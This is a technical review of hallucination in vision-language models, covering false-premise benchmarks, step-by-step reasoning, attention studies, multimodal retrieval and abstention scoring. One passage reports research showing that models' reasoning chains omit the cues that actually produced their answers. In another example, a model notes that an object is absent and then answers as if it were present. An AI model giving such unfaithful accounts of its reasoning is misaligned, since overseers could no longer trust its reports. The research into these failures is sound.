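The stronger models can usually detect that an image does not fit the question, but by default this rarely changes their answer. Prompting them to check for a mismatch is therefore an easy and fairly effective precaution, though it hardly helps a small model like Gemma3-4B.

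The rates in the middle column are probably too high. The judge, GPT-4o mini, checked only whether the text expressed uncertainty, so a model that accurately described the unrelated image could still be counted as having produced a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues used a judge that also had information about what the image showed, and measured a rate of 28.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The questions and prompts were not identical, but a gap between 28% and 98% for the same model means that mirage rates from different studies are not comparable. Even the judge with image information flagged too many replies, since only about 60% of those it flagged were mirages according to human labels.

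Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra, and CounterCount, whose newest closed models are Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not test it either. Applying any of these rates to the models released in autumn 2026 would be a mistake. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate fell from 45.0% in the smallest model tested to 28.1% in the largest, so larger models may still make these errors, but less often.

### Questions that presuppose something false

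Every question in Phantom-0 presupposes an image that does not exist. Other questions come with a real image but presuppose an object that is not in it, like the diver beside the fish. In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied cases where the absent object resembles something in the picture. They drew on a 1975 finding by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus that people were more likely to report having seen an absent object if an earlier question had presupposed it.

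The benchmark uses 258 MSCOCO photos. For each one, a model picked an object that is present, such as a newspaper, and a similar one that is absent, such as a magazine. Each photo has two questions that ask directly whether an object is there and two about the position of an absent object. For the second pair, the correct response is to reject the premise. The table's averages are for the ten models without step-by-step reasoning, and all figures are percentages of correct answers.

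| Example question | Average of ten models | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Plus with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | 97.2 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Is the magazine in the image? | 76.0 | 79.8 | 78.3 |
| Is the television in the upper or lower half? | 71.9 | 93.8 | 63.2 |
| Is the magazine in the upper or lower half? | 45.2 | 74.8 | 36.8 |

Similar objects and false premises each cause errors, and together they cause many more. Among the models that reasoned, more than two thirds of the errors on questions combining the two occurred where the same model had correctly said the object was absent when asked directly. Accepting the premise caused these errors, so confusion between the two objects is only part of the explanation.

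Reasoning made this worse for all five models that Wang, Cui and colleagues tested with and without it. Their average on the last type of question fell from 60.9% to 40.2%. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus was asked whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign. It wrote in its reasoning that there was no licence plate, but concluded that it had to answer anyway, treated another sign as the plate and chose "right". The model set aside a correct observation to give the kind of answer the question required, so the error came from neither perception nor a prior about street scenes.

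The benchmark has some weaknesses. One model wrote the object pairs and another graded the answers, although human checks confirmed 99.1% of the absent objects and 95.5% of the grades. A second grader lowered one model's score on the hardest questions from 68.6% to 54.3%, mostly because it was stricter about replies that rejected the premise and then gave a position anyway. The ten models tested included none from OpenAI or Anthropic, and only small open ones from Google. The questions also offer only two options, both wrong, which pushes a model toward a wrong answer more than an open question would. People do ask such questions, though, usually because they believe the object is there.

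## Step-by-step reasoning: where it helps and where it adds errors

Most leading VLMs can now write a reasoning chain before they answer, but whether this helps depends on the task. Reasoning before answering lowered accuracy on PVFH-Bench's false-premise questions and slightly raised it on CounterCount's altered pictures.

There are two main arguments for step-by-step reasoning. First, a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a one-word answer allows little computation for a problem whose steps depend on each other. Writing out intermediate results adds computation and lets later steps build on earlier ones. Second, the written steps include intermediate claims, such as the direction of the fish's mouth, which a checker can test one by one.

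### Reasoning in four stages

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-CoT*, trained a model to reason in four stages and mark each with a pair of tags. For the fish question, the stages might look like this:

- summary, which outlines the task: "Work out from the fish's anatomy where it feeds";
- caption, which describes the relevant parts of the image: "The mouth is on the underside of the head";
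- reasoning: "Fish with such mouths feed on the bottom, so this one probably does too";
- conclusion, the only stage the user sees: "On the bottom".

The format puts most perception steps in the caption and most inference steps in the reasoning stage. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, an open model from Meta, on about 99,000 examples that GPT-4o wrote in this format. For comparison, they also trained the same model on the original questions and answers without reasoning chains. The table gives each version's percentage accuracy on MMStar, a benchmark that scores six skills separately.

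| Skill | Original model | Trained on answers only | Trained on staged chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45.2 | 51.6 | 64.0 |
| Science and technology | 32.8 | 40.0 | 44.8 |
| Logical reasoning | 50.8 | 52.0 | 58.0 |
| Instance reasoning | 57.6 | 65.6 | 63.2 |
| Coarse perception | 66.0 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Fine-grained perception | 46.4 | 48.0 | 46.8 |

The middle column shows results for training on answers alone, which separates the effect of the reasoning chains from that of extra training. Chains added 12.4 points in mathematics, but the model did slightly better without them on fine-grained perception. On HallusionBench, training with chains raised the score from 40.3 to 47.8, while training on answers alone raised it to 42.9.

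Xu and colleagues also let the model redo an earlier stage, which is sensible because good reasoning cannot make up for a bad caption. At each stage the model writes several candidates, and a second model scores them. If none scores above a threshold, the previous stage may be at fault, so the model rewrites it and tries again. This raised the average score over six benchmarks from 62.4 to 65.5.

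### How an early error spreads

Suppose the photo of the fish is dark and the model writes:

1. The fish's mouth points up.
2. Fish with upturned mouths usually feed at the surface.
3. So this fish probably feeds at the surface.

The first step is false, the second is true and the third follows from the other two. A checker that looked only at general facts and logic would miss the false step and accept the wrong answer. Such errors are more likely in longer chains. If each of six steps is right 95% of the time, and errors are independent and never repaired, the whole chain is right only 74% of the time.

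A model could correct an error later in its reasoning, because the image stays in its context. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often hallucinations carry over from the reasoning chain to the final answer, applying CHAIR separately to each in two reasoning models, MM-Eureka and R1-Onevision. When a chain contained a hallucination, most but not all answers did too, and the rate was higher than for Qwen2.5-VL, the model both are based on. When the chain had no hallucinations, the answer was almost always free of them too.

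A clean chain therefore suggests a clean answer but does not guarantee one. In the PVFH-Bench example, Qwen3.5-Plus correctly wrote that there was no licence plate but then gave its position. The association in CHAIR may also arise simply because easy photos tend to produce both clean chains and clean answers. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) report a correlation above 0.96 between hallucination in R1-Onevision-7B's chains and in its answers. They had asked for detailed descriptions, which can largely repeat what is already in the chain. The connection is looser for questions with one short answer, which may be why Uppaal and colleagues found only a weak correspondence between correct answers and faithful chains.

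Changing the reasoning chains is a better test of whether they matter. Fang and colleagues took models' own chains, removed the 10% of tokens that carried the least information, and trained the models on the shortened chains with the original answers. Hallucinations fell, although the training data contained no new information about the images. Their full method also trains on correct answers and on chains corrected by a stronger model, so its further improvement can't be attributed to cleaner chains alone.

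### Longer chains and lower perception scores

In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (May 2025) compared eight reasoning models with Qwen2.5-VL, the non-reasoning model on which all eight were built. On five benchmarks that emphasise perception, every reasoning model hallucinated more than its base, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. In one example, the reasoning model counted three people where there were four. Hallucination rose less in models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone than in those that had first imitated example reasoning chains.

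This comparison does not isolate the effect of writing a reasoning chain, because the additional training also changed the models. When Liu and colleagues kept the chain's format but left it empty, accuracy fell on both perception and reasoning tasks. If the chain alone caused the problem, emptying it should have improved perception. Some of the loss probably comes from the training, although an empty chain is also an unusual input for a model trained to fill it.

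A better comparison varies the length of the chain within one model. Liu and colleagues tried three ways of doing this: capping the number of tokens, adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue, and steering its internal activations. For steering, they averaged the activations over long chains and over short ones, layer by layer, and took the difference, d. They then added a multiple of this difference while the model was writing:

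new activation = old activation + α × d

A positive α lengthens the chain and a negative one shortens it. Accuracy generally rose with length up to a point that depended on the task, then fell. Longer chains worked better on MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, while short or moderate ones worked better on MMHal-Bench, which tests for hallucination. Models tend to write long chains when a question is hard, so d could partly represent difficulty, and the steering might change more than length. The chains were short, at most 600 tokens for reasoning and 300 for perception, so the best lengths may be quite different for newer models.

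A score at a single chain length doesn't show this trade-off, so Liu and colleagues assembled RH-Bench, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions, and proposed a measure called RH-AUC. They measure a model's reasoning accuracy and perception accuracy at several chain lengths, then rescale each accuracy so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. They plot reasoning on the horizontal axis and perception on the vertical axis, and RH-AUC is the area under the resulting curve. A high value means that perception stays accurate at the lengths where reasoning is good.

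Ocean-R1-7B had the highest RH-AUC, at 0.63, while R1-OneVision-7B and LLM-R1-3B had the lowest, at 0.46. Larger models scored higher on average. But RH-AUC is a poor guide to accuracy, probably because of the rescaling. ThinkLite-VL-7B was more accurate than Ocean-R1-3B on both perception (63.3% vs. 52.8%) and reasoning (50.4% vs. 45.6%), yet its RH-AUC was slightly lower (0.52 vs. 0.53). RH-AUC should therefore be reported alongside the accuracies.

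### What attention can show about causes

Liu and colleagues attribute the extra hallucinations to reduced attention to the image. Their reasoning model gave a smaller share of its attention to the visual tokens than the base model did, particularly in deeper layers, and a larger share to the instructions. Steering the model towards longer reasoning chains reduced the image's share further. In one example, the model correctly reported a grey wall after a chain of normal length but answered incorrectly after a longer one.

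Some decline in attention to the image is unavoidable, because each new word takes a share of the total. If a model gave equal attention to every token, an image of 256 tokens would receive 84% of the attention when followed by a 50-token question. After the model generated 600 more tokens, the image would receive 28%.

An image can still influence a model's answer when attention to it is low, because later steps can take information about the image from text the model has already written, such as "the mouth points down". An attention map shows where a model draws its input from at each step, which can suggest an explanation for an error. Testing that explanation requires changing something and seeing whether the answer changes.

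In November 2026, Sammani and Deligiannis measured attention to the image in eight open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families (*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*). Attention peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, in all the models and on all four image benchmarks. They then deleted every visual token from the model's memory after 50, 100, 200 or 300 generated tokens and let it finish without them. The table gives the resulting accuracy, in percent, for two of the models.

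| Benchmark and model | Image kept | Deleted after 50 | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath (mathematics), Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| WeMath, Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| LogicVista (logic), Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.9 | 34.4 | 42.9 | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.6 | 27.9 | 35.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 73.8 |
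| HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.7 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.6 | 75.6 |

Deleting the image after about 200 tokens usually made little difference. This is partly because deletion cannot affect a finished answer, and few HallusionBench answers were still being generated by then. But even deleting the image after 50 tokens hardly changed the results on that benchmark. The models seem to have extracted the necessary information from the image early on and then relied on their own text.

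A model can therefore answer correctly even as its attention to the image declines, so declining attention alone is a weak explanation for hallucination. It does help explain why a false perception step tends to go uncorrected. If a model writes early on that the mouth points up and then hardly attends to the image again, it is unlikely to correct the mistake. But the experiment measured only final accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the later parts of the chains contained more hallucinations once the image was removed.

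Sammani and Deligiannis also found that larger models reached higher peaks of attention to the image, and they suggest that larger models rely more on visual evidence. But the peak is the highest value in any part of the network, and a larger network has more parts where a high value can occur. The deletion results are mixed. When the image was deleted after 50 tokens, Qwen3-VL-32B lost more than the 2B model on LogicVista (23.7 points against 9.6) but less on WeMath (6.7 against 8.8).

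### Transitions and associations

Two other accounts from 2026 look for the places in a chain where errors begin. Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, concentrate on transition words such as "However" and "Therefore". They measured the model's uncertainty at each token as entropy:

H = −Σ p(word) × log p(word)

The sum is over all the words the model could write next. Entropy counted as high above 1.0, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two or three equally likely words. More than 70% of errors came immediately after high-entropy transitions, where attention to the image was also low.

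Models rarely recovered from errors on their own. Only four of the 63 cases examined contained spontaneous reflection, and prompting the model to reflect led to a successful correction in eight of 72. Phrases like "Let me check" are weak evidence that a model has rechecked the image. In one example, the model wrote this phrase, but its attention to the image did not rise.

Ma and colleagues instead blame associative steps, in which R1-Onevision-7B moves from what the image shows to what usually goes with it. GPT-5 labelled the segments of each reasoning chain as associative or normal, and three annotators checked the labels. Associative segments had about five times the hallucination rate of normal ones. The difference is partly due to the definition, because a step that goes beyond the visible scene is more likely to contain something the image does not support.

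Their remedy gives some independent support. It uses the visual tokens to estimate the uncertainty of each candidate word, and at steps where this uncertainty is high, it makes the most uncertain words less likely. With GRIT-3B, a small reasoning model, this reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object from 23.8% to 16.0% and raised accuracy on POPE's random setting from 78.1% to 81.0%. Weak visual support evidently contributes to the errors, but penalising weakly supported words might help whether or not the step is an association.

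The two accounts may describe some of the same errors. For example, "However, since this is a harbour, there are probably boats" is both a transition and an association. Transitions and associations could both become more common when an image is hard to interpret, so neither study shows that they cause the hallucinations. It would still be useful for a verifier to check them first.

### Why medical studies disagree

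*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable figure for step-by-step reasoning. Across 11 models and seven tasks, reasoning reduced hallucination in 86.4% of comparisons. For the plain chain-of-thought condition, the researchers added only "Let's think step by step" to each question.

The tasks came from *Med-HALT* (2023), a benchmark for language models, and contained no images. Three test reasoning, for example by offering a wrong answer as the correct one or asking a nonsensical question. The other four test memory, such as recalling a paper's title from its number in the PubMed database. "Hallucination" here means a wrong answer, which loses a quarter of a point, while a right answer earns one point. The 86.4% counts improvements and does not measure their size, which Kim and colleagues describe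 as moderate for recent models.

Results on medical text are mixed. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) found a hallucination rate of 68.7% for models with explicit reasoning and 64.7% for those without, and observed that reasoning chains carried early false premises into later steps. But it compared different models, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between them, while Kim and colleagues changed only the prompt for the same model.

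In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also varied the prompt, using medical images. They tested seven models on five benchmarks, asking once for a single word or phrase and once for step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning lowered each model's average accuracy, and it reduced accuracy in 34 of the 35 pairings of model and benchmark. The average loss ranged from 1.4 points for Grok-4-Fast to 14.3 for Hulu-Med-7B, a medical model. Gemini-3-Flash fell from 72.1% to 67.0%. On general benchmarks, which included mathematics and science diagrams, step-by-step reasoning improved Qwen3-VL's accuracy.

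Wu and colleagues attribute the medical result to the difficulty of perception. A lesion can be subtle, and a reasoning chain makes the model state an uncertain impression and then build on it. To test this explanation, they gave the models the location of the relevant region on SLAKE, a benchmark of radiology questions. The gap between direct answers and chains fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points for InternVL3-8B and from 6.2 to 1.3 for Lingshu-7B. Adding an expert-level description of the image closed the gap for both models, but such a description may contain the answer, so giving only the location is a better test.

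They also found that blurring, blacking out or removing the image hurt chains more than direct answers. This fits poorly with the idea that reasoning simply makes models ignore images. A chain may depend heavily on the model's first reading of the image and little on the image after that, which would agree with the deletion experiment. A model writing a chain may also notice more often that the image is missing and decline to answer, which would count as an error. Some of the original gap may come from the prompts, since asking for a single word or phrase suits benchmarks with short reference answers.

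The type of task probably explains most of the disagreement. Text-only questions have no visual perception step to get wrong. A geometry problem with a clear diagram is usually easy to perceive but hard to solve, so step-by-step reasoning can help a lot. In a question about a faint lesion, the main difficulty is seeing the lesion, and there may be little left to infer. LLaVA-CoT's MMStar scores show the same pattern outside medicine.

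### Is the chain how the model got its answer?

A reasoning chain can describe an image correctly and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Suppose a user writes "I think it's a bottom feeder" about a fish in an image, and the model agrees because the user said so. If the model then writes that the mouth points down and that such fish feed on the bottom, both steps are true and the chain is faithful to the image. It lacks faithfulness of the reasoning, however, because it omits the user's suggestion, which produced the answer. A chain can also report the model's reasoning accurately but describe the image incorrectly, as when the model misreads the mouth, writes down that misreading and gives a wrong answer based on it.

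Comparing the chain with the image tests only whether the chain matches the image. Uppaal and colleagues' unfaithful perception rate, for instance, measures how often perception steps fail to do so. To test whether the chain includes what caused the answer, researchers can add a cue that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes with the cue and the chain does not mention it, the chain has left out a cause.

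Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, ran such tests on VLMs with misleading cues in both text and images. The chains rarely mentioned subtle image cues, even in models specialised for reasoning, but mentioned explicit text cues more often. Many models also showed what the researchers call inconsistent reasoning, where the model reasons correctly towards one answer and then abruptly switches to another. Such a switch could be a sign that something outside the chain influenced the answer. But a chain may still omit a cue without any such switch, and even if it mentions the cue, it may omit something else.

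Researchers can also edit the reasoning chain and check whether the answer changes. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) did this with models whose chains contain pieces of the image as well as text. Changing the text altered the answers considerably, but changing the image pieces barely affected them, so the visual evidence these models displayed was largely irrelevant to their answers.

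*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) points out that on benchmarks where every question has a correct answer, a mismatch between a model's reasoning chain and its answer may only mean that the question was too hard. To avoid this problem, the study tested whether people and VLMs follow rules they have stated themselves, and found that only people did.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know where one fish feeds may only need correct steps and a conclusion that follows from them. A developer who wants to predict how the model will handle new photos needs to know what its answers depend on, because a hidden cue that led to the right answer for this fish may lead to wrong answers for many others.

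## Retrieved evidence: what it can and cannot correct

Step-by-step reasoning reorganises the information a model already has, while retrieval adds new evidence. *Ask in Any Modality* (2025), a survey of multimodal RAG, calls the component that finds this evidence the retriever. When the question is about a photo, the retriever depends on some interpretation of that photo, so perception errors can occur before the search begins.

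### From a photo to a few passages

"Where does this fish feed?" is a poor search query because "this fish" means nothing without the photo. In *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG*, Chen, Wongso and colleagues (2025) give a VLM the photo and the question, have it summarise the photo in one sentence, and add that sentence to the question. The query might then become "Where does this fish feed? A fish with its mouth on the underside of its head." A system can also search with all or part of the photo itself.

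Many systems combine two kinds of search. One is keyword search, which ranks passages by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight, for example log(N ÷ n) for a word that occurs in n of N passages. In a collection of 10,000 passages, a word found in ten of them would have a weight of 6.9, and a word found in half of them would have a weight of 0.7. Keyword search works well for names and technical terms, but it could miss a passage that uses a different term for the same feature, such as the anatomical term "inferior mouth".

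Embedding search turns the query and every passage into vectors and ranks the passages by how closely their vectors align with the query's. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so "inferior mouth" can match "mouth on the underside". Models such as CLIP place pictures and text in the same vector space, so a photo can serve as the query. But similar vectors mostly indicate a similar topic, so a passage about fish with upturned mouths may score almost as high as the one that answers the question.

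The two methods score passages on different scales, so adding their scores would make little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only the positions in each list:

score(d) = Σ 1 ÷ (k + rank of d)

The sum is over the lists that contain passage d, and k is a constant, often 60. Here is an invented example for the fish.

| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth position and diet | 2 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.0323 |
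| Life on the riverbed | 3 | 3 | 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317 |
| Bait for bottom fishing | 1 | – | 1/61 = 0.0164 |
| Jaw muscles of the sturgeon | – | 1 | 1/61 = 0.0164 |

The passages that both methods found rank above those that only one method ranked first, because a large k makes the difference in score between first and third place tiny. With k = 0, the bait guide would score 1 and rank above the riverbed passage, which would score 0.67.

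A reranker then processes the query together with each shortlisted passage and scores the match. This is slower than comparing precomputed vectors, so it is practical only for a short list. Chen, Wongso and colleagues retrieve ten items, split them into paragraphs, rerank the paragraphs and keep at most three. They also discard paragraphs that score below a threshold, which is either 0.1 or the median of the ten best scores minus 1.5 times their typical deviation from it, whichever is higher. The median-based part can hardly ever affect the result, because at least half of any set of scores lie at or above the median. With five or more paragraphs, the top three always pass it, and only the floor of 0.1 can remove them. The remaining paragraphs go into the model's prompt, each with a numbered tag, alongside the photo and the question.

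### A misread photo spoils the search

Suppose the search returns this textbook sentence: "Fish with the mouth on the underside feed on the bottom, and fish with an upturned mouth feed at the surface." This gives a model that has read the photo correctly the fact it lacked. But a model that misreads the mouth as upturned will still answer "at the surface", and the textbook will appear to support that answer.

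When a model misreads a photo, the error also gets into its search query. If it wrongly sees "a fish with an upturned mouth" and searches for that, it retrieves passages about surface feeders that are true and agree with each other. Retrieving more of them makes the answer look better supported without adding any evidence about the photo. Text can help indirectly, for example by listing features of a species that the model can compare with the photo, but the model must still look at the photo again and read it more accurately to correct the error.

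*GroundSight* (Chen, Chen and Hong, 2025) gives an example of a search that failed because it used the whole photo instead of the relevant part. For a question about a car parked in a street, searching with the whole photo returned an entry on Ocean Grove, a town in New Jersey, while searching with a crop of the car returned the Toyota Prius v.

Cropping does not help if the photo shows something related to the subject of the question but not the subject itself, such as a nest when the question is about the bird that built it. According to *Breaking the Visual Shortcuts in Multimodal Knowledge-Based Visual Question Answering* (2025), the right document in such cases is often missing from the results of mKG-RAG, a system that organises retrieved documents into a graph of entities and relations. The graph can contain only what the first search found, and rerankers can only reorder those results.

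A VLM can misread a retrieved image just as it can misread the input image. *Visual-RAG* (2025) tested eight VLMs on text-only questions whose answers were visible in retrieved images, and the models struggled to extract the answer from a single relevant image.

### Active Retrieval Augmentation

Retrieval can also cause errors about things that are plainly visible. An early study, *Alleviating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models with Active Retrieval Augmentation* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), gave LLaVA-1.5 captioned MSCOCO photos to help it answer POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects. In the popular setting, the model's accuracy fell from 85.5% without retrieval to 51.6% when the system used the text of the question to search for images. Recall was 99.9% and precision 50.8%, so the model was answering "yes" to almost everything.

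Qu and colleagues suspect that images found this way contain too much irrelevant content besides the object. Another possible reason is that a search for "Is there a chair in the image?" finds photos of chairs whether or not the user's photo has one. However, matching the question against captions should then do similar harm, yet it raised accuracy slightly, to 86.7%. Searching with the user's photo worked best, at 86.9%.

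Their full system, Active Retrieval Augmentation (ARA), searches with the whole photo and with a crop of the object in question. It reranks the results by comparing a caption of the input with the captions of the retrieved images. It also tries to avoid unnecessary searches. For an answer a, image V and question Q, it calculates

M = log [p(a | V, Q) ÷ p(a | Q)]

and retrieves only if M is below a threshold. If the image raises the probability of the answer from 0.5 to 0.9, M is 0.59. If the image raises it only to 0.52, M is 0.04, which suggests that the model is answering mainly from the question. This measures how much the image changed the answer, but says nothing about whether the model read the image correctly. A model that confidently misreads the fish's mouth would have a high M, and the system would not search.

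ARA raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 85.5% to 87.5% in POPE's popular setting and from 83.6% to 84.5% in the adversarial one. The gain came from missing fewer objects, but in the adversarial setting the model also invented more. Precision there fell from 90.7% to 87.4%, which works out to an increase from about 115 to about 175 false "yes" answers on 1,500 absent objects. The conditions favoured ARA, since the photos in its main retrieval database and in this part of POPE both come from MSCOCO.

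### Searching while reasoning

A single search may miss something that becomes obviously necessary only later. Once a model has identified a fish as a sturgeon, for instance, it can search for the diet of sturgeons. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Iterative RAG for Knowledge Visual Question Answering*, built a system called MI-RAG around this idea:

1. The model describes the photo with the question in view, and the system searches with the question and the description.
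2. It searches two collections, Wikipedia text and two million image-text pairs. For the pairs, it averages the similarity of the texts and the similarity of the pictures.
3. The model summarises the useful findings in a "reasoning record".
4. It uses the records to write new queries, including some for facts that are still missing, and the system searches again.
5. After four further rounds in the main experiments, the model answers from the photo, the question and all the records.

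The table shows results with Gemini 2.5 Flash on subsets of InfoSeek and Encyclopedic VQA, two benchmarks that test knowledge of encyclopaedic facts about something in a photo. Recall is the percentage of questions for which the system retrieved the correct entity.

| Version | InfoSeek accuracy | InfoSeek recall | Encyclopedic VQA accuracy | Encyclopedic VQA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query, image-text pairs only | 46.7 | 87.3 | 50.8 | 47.1 |
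| Several queries, both collections | 54.1 | 91.4 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| The same, with repeated rounds | 61.8 | 94.4 | 63.3 | 67.3 |

Repeating the retrieval clearly helped, but better queries may not be the main reason. Between the first and fourth rounds, accuracy on InfoSeek rose by 6.1 points, while recall rose by only 2.2. Much of that accuracy gain must have come from something other than finding new entities, such as the extra passages about the same entity or the extra computation that every round adds.

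In at least 32% of the InfoSeek questions, the system found the right entity and still gave a wrong answer. The passages may not have contained the fact, or a summary may have dropped it, since the final step uses the records instead of the passages. More material can also make a weak model less accurate. When Choi and colleagues increased the number of image-text pairs from 10 to 20, recall rose for both models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 61.8% to 65.7%, but Gemma-3-4B's fell from 52.7% to 49.0%.

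Identifying what is in the photo remained a large obstacle. Starting with results from Google Lens, Google's image search service, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the simpler questions in Encyclopedic VQA from 61.4% to 75.5%. Further rounds can only partly make up for a poor visual match, because MI-RAG changes only the text of the query and compares the images the same way each time.

RIV-CoT addresses the perception problem by retrieving from the photo itself. In *DrivingVQA*, Corbière, Roburin and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on questions from French driving theory tests. When the model mentions a relevant object, it writes the coordinates of a box around it. The system then pauses the model, cuts out that region with a 50% margin, encodes the crop and inserts its visual tokens after the coordinates. The model then continues its reasoning. In one example, the question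 is whether the driver can overtake a truck. With a plain reasoning chain, the model approves, but with RIV-CoT it examines the rear-view mirror and reports a vehicle about to overtake.

The exam score, which requires selecting every correct option, rose from 56.2% with ordinary reasoning chains to 59.3% with RIV-CoT. The share of chains that GPT-4o mini judged to match the expert explanation rose from 20.8% to 25.4%. So even with RIV-CoT, more than half of the correct answers came with reasoning that did not match the expert's. Six people took the test under time pressure and averaged 79.6%.

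The model also has to find the right region. In a variant that collects the crops before reasoning, replacing the model's own crops with the correct ones raised the score by 3.3 points. In an earlier version of the paper, *Retrieval-Based Interleaved Visual Chain-of-Thought in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (2025), a model that received the photo cut mechanically into four parts scored 60.7%, slightly above RIV-CoT. That model's prompt also included the names of the relevant objects, which gave it an unfair advantage, but some of the benefit of crops may come from seeing the photo at a higher resolution.

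### CRAG-MM and the value of declining

CRAG-MM is a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about 5,000 images, 3,000 of them taken with Meta's smart glasses. The questions resemble what a wearer might ask, such as what a product costs or how many passengers a car can seat. Meta used it for a 2025 KDD Cup competition with three tasks: answering from an image-based knowledge graph, answering with web search as well, and holding a conversation over several turns. The search tools were designed to return some misleading results.

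A fully correct answer scored 1 point, a useful answer with a minor error 0.5, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer −1. Ignoring the half points, a system that is right with probability p scores an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points by answering, so it should decline whenever p is below 50%.

Chen, Wongso and colleagues entered as team CRUISE and came third in the first task. Chen, Chen and Hong entered GroundSight. Both teams used Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a small open model from 2024. The table gives percentages from each team's own tests, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The fourth column is calculated from the others.

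| System | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Wrong, as share of answers given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUISE, no retrieval | 25.0 | 15.4 | 59.6 | 70 | −34.6 |
| CRUISE, plain retrieval | 27.9 | 9.6 | 62.5 | 69 | −34.6 |
| CRUISE, full system | 14.4 | 82.7 | 2.9 | 17 | 11.5 |
| GroundSight, no retrieval | 22.2 | 12.0 | 65.8 | 75 | −43.6 |
| GroundSight, trained to decline, no retrieval | 11.8 | 69.1 | 19.1 | 62 | −7.4 |
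| GroundSight, full system | 9.0 | 77.1 | 13.9 | 61 | −4.9 |

Plain retrieval slightly increased CRUISE's hallucination rate because the model declined to answer less often. If the sample was 104 questions, which fits the percentages, retrieval produced three more correct answers and three more wrong ones.

Both full systems hallucinated far less, mostly because they answered far fewer questions. If GroundSight's original model had declined questions at random until it answered as few as the full system, its rate of wrong answers would have fallen from 65.8% to about 17%. The full system reached 13.9%, so answering fewer questions is enough to explain about 94% of the reduction. GroundSight's answers were still wrong more often than right, and a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

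Declining questions at random would account for about 84% of CRUISE's reduction, taking the rate from 59.6% to about 12%. The remaining drop to 2.9% came from choosing which questions to answer. The system writes one answer with the retrieved text and one without it, declines if they disagree, and has a verifier check the answer. This selection appears to work, though the 17% error rate among the answers it gave is an uncertain estimate if it represents three errors in 18 answers. The number of correct answers also fell by almost half compared with plain retrieval.

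Abstention is useful in smart glasses, where a confident wrong answer about an ingredient could do harm. But when a model can abstain, a lower hallucination rate does not necessarily mean it has become better at answering. Results for such models should include the share of questions answered and the error rate among those answers.

### When the sources disagree

A model with retrieval can draw on the image, its parametric knowledge and the retrieved text, and any two of these can conflict. Alzahrani and colleagues' altered pictures create a conflict between the image and parametric knowledge. Retrieved text can conflict with either one, and it may also be about the wrong subject.

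GroundSight's tests include several such conflicts. One question asked for the typical filling of the Chinese steamed bun in a photo. Without retrieval, Llama-3.2 correctly answered pork. After the search returned an entry on blood soup, the model replied that the filling was not blood soup, since the photo showed a bun. This answer recognised the mismatch between the text and the image, but it addressed the retrieved text instead of naming the filling. In another case, the model identified Nat King Cole in a mural and correctly calculated his age when his television show began. After the search returned an entry on the clothing company Levi Strauss, it answered "I don't know".

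Over 1,938 questions, retrieving with a cropped image lowered accuracy from 22.2% to 17.8%. Chen, Chen and Hong then had the model describe the relevant object before it saw the search results, and accuracy rose to 25.6%. In some cases the model repeated its own description as the answer and ignored the retrieved text. Whether a model follows its own description or the retrieved text therefore seems to depend partly on the procedure, not only on which is more reliable. Relying on its own description also raised the share of wrong answers from 65.4% to 70.6%, and the model declined only 3.8% of the questions. With this procedure it again identified Nat King Cole, but got his age wrong.

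No fixed rule for choosing between photo and text would handle all these cases, because photos and texts support different kinds of claim. Some conflicts are also only apparent. If a passage about sturgeons mentions whiskers and the photo shows none, both may be right, since the fish may not be a sturgeon or its whiskers may be out of view.

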